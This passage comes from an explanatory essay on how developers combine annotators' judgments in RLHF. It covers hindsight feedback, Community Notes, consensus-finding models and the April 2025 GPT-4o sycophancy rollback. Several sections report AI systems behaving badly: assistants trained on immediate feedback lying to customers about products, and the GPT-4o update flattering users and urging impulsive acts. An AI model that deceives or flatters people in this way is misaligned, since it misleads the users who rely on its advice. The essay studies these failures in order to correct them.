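Kleinberg and Mullainathan also suggest asking a small sample of people what they want on reflection, and using their answers to interpret a much larger set of clicks. Similarly, developers could have experts carefully check a few hundred answers, estimate how much tone, length and flattery swayed ordinary annotators on those answers, and adjust the remaining comparisons. This would correct the ranking of the two answers about medicines if tone had about the same effect in every comparison. It would not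 correct a bias that the experts shared or that nobody had thought to measure.

### Helping annotators check answers

Developers can also try to prevent the error by making answers easier to check. In the example of the two medicines, suppose annotators who look up the interaction are no longer swayed by tone. They compare 1 with 0 and choose the correct answer 73 per cent of the time, while the others choose it 38 per cent of the time. If a share s of annotators look it up, the correct answer wins a majority when

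0.73s + 0.38(1 − s) > 0.5,

which means that s must be above about 35 per cent. Checking by a minority can therefore be enough to reverse the ranking, although the wrong answer will still get many votes.

The clearest successes are in tasks where a program can check the answers. In one method Lambert describes for teaching models to follow instructions, developers ask a model, for example, to describe the ocean in lower-case letters, ask it again without that requirement, and automatically mark the description that meets the requirement as preferred. Lambert reports that in such narrow domains, pairs built this way can be better training data than pairs judged for quality by people. Annotators' tastes don't affect which answer is preferred, but the method covers only requirements that a program can test.

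For other questions, annotators need sources, time or expert help, and the help can bring its own errors. A language model asked to check an answer may give another wrong answer that sounds confident, especially if it learned from the same data as the model that wrote the first one. Group discussion may also spread one member's mistake. Developers should judge help by whether it brings annotators closer to independently verified answers, because shared errors could also make annotators agree more or feel more confident.

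A simple warning may not be enough to protect people from flattery. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might change their preferences if they could see that a model was being sycophantic, but they leave the study of disclaimers and user training to future research. Their participants described the approving and disapproving models as objective or fair about equally often, so they apparently didn't notice the flattery on their own.

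### Feedback after the consequences

Liang and colleagues' remedy is to collect feedback after the customer has seen the consequences. They simulate these consequences because waiting for real ones would be slow and sometimes dangerous.

1. The assistant talks to a customer, who decides what to do.
2. A language model predicts the outcome of that decision, without relying on what the assistant claimed.
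3. The evaluator sees the predicted outcome and then says which conversation was better.
4. The researchers train the assistant on these comparisons in the usual way.

Suppose no television in the shop has 8K resolution. If the assistant says so, the customer buys nothing, and the result is worth 0. If it lies, she buys a television that she expects to be worth 1 but is actually worth −1. She therefore rates the lie above honesty if asked immediately, but below it if she first sees an accurate simulation of the outcome. If the simulation wrongly reports 8K resolution a fifth of the time, her average rating of the lie is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, which is still below the 0 for honesty. The simulation would have to be wrong more than half the time for the lie to rate higher.

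The prediction must not depend on what the assistant said. An assistant can raise a customer's hopes by exaggerating, but it can't change how the television performs in the simulation. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that even an inaccurate simulation gives the assistant no reason to deceive.

The test with 200 people supports the method. The figures below compare the two trained assistants.

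| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the advice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The regret rate comes from asking buyers whether they would keep the product or return it. Some of the improvement carried over to tasks outside the shop. On a set of benchmarks that test for made-up facts, the average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight. A sycophancy score, where lower is better, improved much less, from 0.685 to 0.667.

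The shop is a favourable setting because a table of features determines whether a television meets the requirement. There is no such table for a simulation of Mira's next year on drug A. If the model that runs the simulation makes the assistant's mistake of treating A as harmless, it will predict a healthy year, and the bad advice will look correct in hindsight. The assistant would then be wrong even though it had no incentive to lie.

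Judging advice by its real consequences avoids this problem but introduces luck. A patient may recover after bad advice or suffer a rare side effect after good advice. The resulting errors in judgment are mostly random, so they tend to cancel out over many patients. Other errors remain because people see only the consequences of what they did. In the test with 200 people, participants who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products, so an assistant that wrongly told them no television was suitable could have kept their good opinion.

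People also have to recognize a bad outcome. A television buyer can check the screen's resolution, but someone whom a model persuaded not to apologize may lose a friend and conclude that the friend was unreasonable, so she might rate the advice just as highly a year later.

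## Annotators as judges or as people with interests

An annotator who rates flattering advice highly may be reporting what she enjoys reading or judging what would help her. If she is reporting what she enjoys, her rating can be accurate even when the advice is bad. Developers therefore have to decide which of these they want from annotators before they can say that an annotator has made a mistake.

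### Three roles for annotators

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may have authority, which gives the designers a reason to follow their decision because of who made it, even if the designers think it is wrong. The table adapts Coyne's recommendations to a comparison of two answers.

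| Role | Whom to ask | What to ask | How to combine the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer fits our guidelines better? | Majority vote, ignoring dissent as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Which answer is more accurate? | Majority vote |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample | Which answer would most users prefer? | Keep the share who chose each answer |
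| Authority | A random or representative sample | Which answer should the model give? | A rule that people have reason to accept as fair |

Coyne uses Condorcet's theorem to justify deciding factual questions by majority vote. But recording only the winner discards the size of the majority, which is also evidence. Coyne also points out that a varied group may be more useful than a proportional one for judging whether an answer is harmful, because people in a particular situation may notice dangers that others miss.

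The question "Which do you prefer?" is not in the table because it fits several roles. An annotator may treat it as a poll question, as a vote on what the model should do, or, if she has just read the company's guidelines, as a request to apply them. An annotator asked "Which is better for the user?" has to judge somebody else's welfare, and her answer is like the scores that judges give one another in Segal and Zhou's method. Coyne suspects that unclear instructions partly explain why annotators so often disagree. If six annotators say which answer they like and four say which is accurate, they may split six to four without disagreeing about anything.

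Developers have used annotators in all three roles. Coyne reports that the OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, said openly that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. In jury learning, the developer openly chooses which groups of annotators determine the result, and in what proportions.

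Some of these roles conflict. Annotators can't represent the public independently if the designers remove those they disagree with. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, who thinks people have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

### Why annotators disagree

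Designers who ignore dissent as noise assume that it comes mostly from error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined this assumption using two datasets with every annotator's reply. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. Among pairs on which at least one annotator had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which answer was better for 39 per cent in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2.

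The researchers read samples of these contested pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. One pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to more than 100 per cent.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
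| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model says it can't do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Errors that some annotators missed or judged less serious therefore contributed to only 14 and 24 per cent of the disagreements. More than three quarters involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, annotators disagreed about whether 356 or 53 words was the better length for an answer.

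These figures are a good reason not to treat every minority as mistaken, but they don't measure how often annotators are wrong. In the earlier example of the two medicines, four annotators would all choose the wrong answer about 15 per cent of the time, and those cases would appear in a dataset as agreement. Some apparent differences of taste may also be errors, for instance if people choose a long answer because they wrongly assume it is more thorough. The researchers who sorted the pairs agreed only moderately about the causes.

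When annotators split evenly, a reward model should ideally give the two answers similar scores. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models and tested them on 500 new examples from each dataset. One model, which predicted scores on HelpSteer2's five-point scale, put the answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed. When some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the average gap was still 1.34 points. Training on every annotator's reply instead of the majority's didn't solve the problem. Replacing the annotators with a language model didn't help either. The one they tested chose a winner for 74 per cent of the contested pairs in MultiPref and 73 per cent of those on which annotators agreed.

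Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict how much people's opinions of an answer vary. If an ordinary reward model scores one strongly contested pair of answers and one that annotators agreed on, the gaps between its scores identify the contested pair slightly less than half the time. On MultiPref, one of the new models identified the contested pair 61.5 per cent of the time and predicted annotators' choices as accurately as an ordinary model. Developers who used it to find contested pairs would still make many mistakes.

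Developers can also change the question they ask annotators. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, so an annotator who liked one answer could still say that only two in ten would choose it. They compared these estimates with an existing reward model's predictions for 150 pairs. The correlation was 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer and 0.57 when it had several. This question helps developers learn what users like but not which answer is true, because an annotator may correctly estimate that seven people in ten would prefer a false one.

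### A medical answer and its tone

Suppose Mira has been taking drug A and asks a language model why the whites of her eyes look yellow. One answer says she is probably tired and needn't worry. The other says yellow eyes can be a sign of liver damage and she should have her liver tested straight away. The second answer is correct, but seven lay annotators prefer the first and three doctors prefer the second.

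If developers count preferences, the reassuring answer wins by seven to three. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices scores it log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher than the other answer.

Now suppose the developers treat the annotators as judges. On earlier questions with known answers, each lay annotator was right 60 per cent of the time and each doctor 90 per cent. If we use the weights for independent judges of different accuracy, the totals are

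7 × log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 2.8 for the reassuring answer, and

3 × log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 6.6 for the correct one.

If both answers were equally likely to be right beforehand, the answer the doctors prefer is now about 98 per cent likely to be right.

The doctors outweigh the lay annotators only if each doctor is right more than about 72 per cent of the time. The result also depends on whether they judge independently. If all three doctors relied on the same textbook and always agreed, they would count as one judge with a weight of 2.2, and the lay annotators would win. But the lay annotators probably aren't independent either, because the same reassuring tone appeals to all of them. If they also count as one judge, their combined weight falls to 0.4 and the doctors win again.

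In a variation, both answers tell Mira to have her liver tested, one gently and the other bluntly. The seven lay annotators prefer the gentle answer and the three doctors prefer the blunt one. The doctors' record on medical facts no longer justifies giving them extra weight. If the annotators are saying what they would want to read, and they all care equally, the gentle answer should win by seven to three. The blunt answer would have the higher total utility only if each doctor cared more than 7/3 ≈ 2.3 times as much as each lay annotator.

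But none of the ten annotators is the patient. A language model can address different people differently, so developers could let Mira choose the tone instead of combining anyone's preferences. Coyne discusses similar examples and thinks evidence should settle the correct dose of a medicine. He leaves tone mainly to the designers, perhaps with evidence about what customers like, because he thinks there is no fact to discover and the product is theirs. That seems to give the designers too much say when the reader is ill, since the tone matters more to her than to them.

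Tone can also have effects that are matters of fact. Suppose 90 out of 100 patients have the test after a blunt answer, but only 80 after a gentle one. Doctors may know this from experience, and a trial could check it. The developers would then have to weigh ten more missed tests against the distress that bluntness causes, and a vote on which answer is better overall doesn't measure either. Coyne recommends collecting a separate judgment on each quality, but acknowledges that somebody still has to decide how much each should count.

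### User ratings against expert testers

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to act on users' approval of an update to GPT-4o, a widely used ChatGPT model, or on its own testers' doubts about it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

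Before the release, OpenAI's evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and no evaluation used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well, and completed the release on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April and later described the launch as "the wrong call".

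A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply. The testers were instead judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended, so they were extending the designers' judgment. OpenAI treated the users' approval as evidence that the update was good for them. A larger test of the same kind probably wouldn't have corrected a bias the users shared.

The episode doesn't show that experts' vague doubts are usually right. These testers noticed something without identifying it. To know how much weight such doubts deserve, OpenAI would have to count how often they came to nothing in other updates. The explanation of what went wrong in training is the company's own early assessment, and outsiders can't check it from the published account.

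OpenAI committed to blocking future launches over such doubts, even when tests with users look good. This is sensible if a delay is much less harmful than a bad release, just as requiring unanimity can be sensible when a wrong change would do serious harm. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but that measure would still miss flattery that people never recognize.

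### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Agreement is better evidence when it comes from people who are unlikely to share a bias. The social network X applies this idea in Community Notes, a fact-checking system in which users write notes about posts and rate one another's notes. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X shows a note publicly only if it has support across the political divide.

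*Gaming Consensus* (2026) explains that the method comes from recommender systems, which predict how someone will rate a film from her other ratings and other people's. Community Notes uses it to separate a note's general helpfulness from its appeal to one side. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula for the rating that rater u is likely to give note n:

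predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the general level of ratings and iᵤ is how generous the rater is. The program infers a position for each rater, fᵤ, and each note, fₙ, from the pattern of ratings, so nobody has to say who is on the left or right. The remaining term, iₙ, measures how helpful people find the note after the other terms are accounted for. A note qualifies for display if iₙ is at least 0.4. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) adds a second condition, that fₙ lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

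Suppose 90 raters have position 1 and ten have position −1, all are equally generous, and μ is 0.3. Raters give a note 1 if they find it helpful and 0 if they find it unhelpful. All 90 raters at position 1 find note P helpful, and all ten at position −1 find it unhelpful. Eighty per cent of each group find note Q helpful.

| | Raters who find it helpful | fₙ | iₙ | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
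| Note P | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| Note Q | 80% | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

The figures for P fit the ratings exactly, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 on the larger side and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 on the smaller. In this example, iₙ is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus μ, so the number of people on each side doesn't affect it. The real program also penalizes large values, and penalizes iₙ five times as heavily as fₙ. It therefore tends to attribute a note's ratings to general helpfulness only when people's positions don't explain them.

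*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a simpler rule, which ranks statements by their lowest rate of agreement in any group. P would score zero and Q 80 per cent. Somebody has to define the groups before the rule can be applied.

Support from both sides makes it less likely that political bias explains the agreement, but both sides may still share other errors. X places raters on a single scale to avoid fitting chance patterns, whereas *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) compares raters on 200 dimensions, using 34.6 million ratings. If old and young people disagree about a note but left and right don't, a single political scale can't represent the disagreement, and the larger age group has more influence.

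Raters can also abuse the system. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* reports simulations in which a minority of raters deliberately mark down helpful notes. The system filters out raters whose ratings consistently conflict with the final decisions, but this can also remove people who are right when most others are wrong, like the doctor Hugo in the example.

Political balance wouldn't help with Mira's question about her eyes, because people of every party like reassurance. If the inferred scale separated doctors from lay annotators instead, each side would support a different answer, so both answers would get the same iₙ and neither would qualify. Community Notes can find what both sides accept, but it can't determine which side is right when they disagree.

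### Training a model to find consensus

A language model can also write a new statement for a group to agree on. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained and tested one with 3,211 people in Britain. Their method has four steps.

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower speed limits.
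2. The language model receives these opinions and writes 16 possible statements.
3. A reward model predicts how much each member would agree with each statement, given that member's own opinion.
4. A social welfare function combines the predictions, and the group sees the statement with the highest result.

Unlike a standard reward model, this one can score the same statement high for one person and low for another, and the developers choose openly how to combine the scores. They can maximize average agreement, for example, or the agreement of the least satisfied member. Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the results of these two aims, perhaps because the statements that did best on average already reflected minority views.

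In 41 per cent of the cases where the group was initially divided, every member at least somewhat agreed with one of the model's statements. The researchers sometimes left out one or two members' opinions without telling them. These members agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less than the others did on a seven-point scale, though they rated the quality about the same. The model was therefore responding to the particular opinions it received.

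Bakker and colleagues warn that a consensus statement may contain false information. If the group discussed Mira's yellow eyes, everyone might accept the advice to rest for a week and see a doctor if her eyes were still yellow. Compromise may be reasonable when setting a speed limit, but waiting a week is dangerous for someone with a damaged liver.

### Negotiated standards

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors, proposes that developers stop treating people's preferences as the target of training. It argues that annotators are usually judging whether an answer meets some standard, such as following the user's instructions. It proposes that the people a system affects negotiate its standards, which should depend on the system's role. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should, among other things, help someone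 make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is best for her when the choice is hard.

Agreeing on a few principles is probably easier than agreeing on a ranking of all possible outcomes. Principles can also protect a minority. In one of Zhi-Xuan and co-authors' examples, most users would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could have a veto. Clear standards would also reduce confusion about which question annotators are answering. If the standard for medical advice is to mention serious risks even when they are unwelcome, the seven lay annotators will know not to judge answers by how comforting they are.

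A standard still doesn't determine which answer is true. An annotator who believes that yellow eyes are harmless can apply this one sincerely and choose the wrong answer. People may also accept the same words for conflicting reasons, which is another case of spurious unanimity. For example, patients might support the principle "respect the user's wishes" because they expect it to give them frank information, while a drug company supports it because it expects most users to wish for reassurance.

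Zhi-Xuan and co-authors suggest that if negotiations fail, each party could use its own system where this does little harm to others. That would work for the tone of Mira's answer. They also suggest using standards that people would agree to in a hypothetical negotiation. This second proposal is harder to defend, because somebody has to predict what people would agree to, and a developer can easily predict that they would agree to what it already wants.

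Someone also has to choose the negotiators, just as someone has to choose which judges to consult about Mira's liver. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors accept that some "we" must endorse the standards, and they call for democratic bodies with legitimate authority over AI systems. Coyne describes a modest step in this direction, Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative group chooses the principles and a language model applies them. The organizers still decide whom the group represents and how to turn its views into a list of principles.

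The objection that someone must choose the judges applies equally to counting preferences, since whoever recruits the annotators influences the vote. If the developers had hired three lay annotators and seven doctors, the correct answer about Mira's eyes would have won by seven to three without any weights. Outsiders should be able to check the choice either way. For medical facts, developers can publish how often their judges were right on questions with verified answers. When a decision calls for representatives, developers can select them by lottery, which prevents choosing people for their opinions.

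Neither method works well for a disputed question about what is good for a person. Such questions have no verified answers, and a lottery would usually leave people in a small minority outvoted, like the care home resident who fasts. The case for giving her own judgment extra weight doesn't depend on how the developers choose the other judges.

Coyne also warns against what he calls responsibility laundering. Developers might claim to defer to experts or representatives while still selecting annotators who agree with the developers. The public would then blame the annotators for harm caused by the developers' own decisions. OpenAI did not make this excuse about GPT-4o, and wrote that user feedback was critical to the decision but that interpreting it correctly was the company's responsibility.
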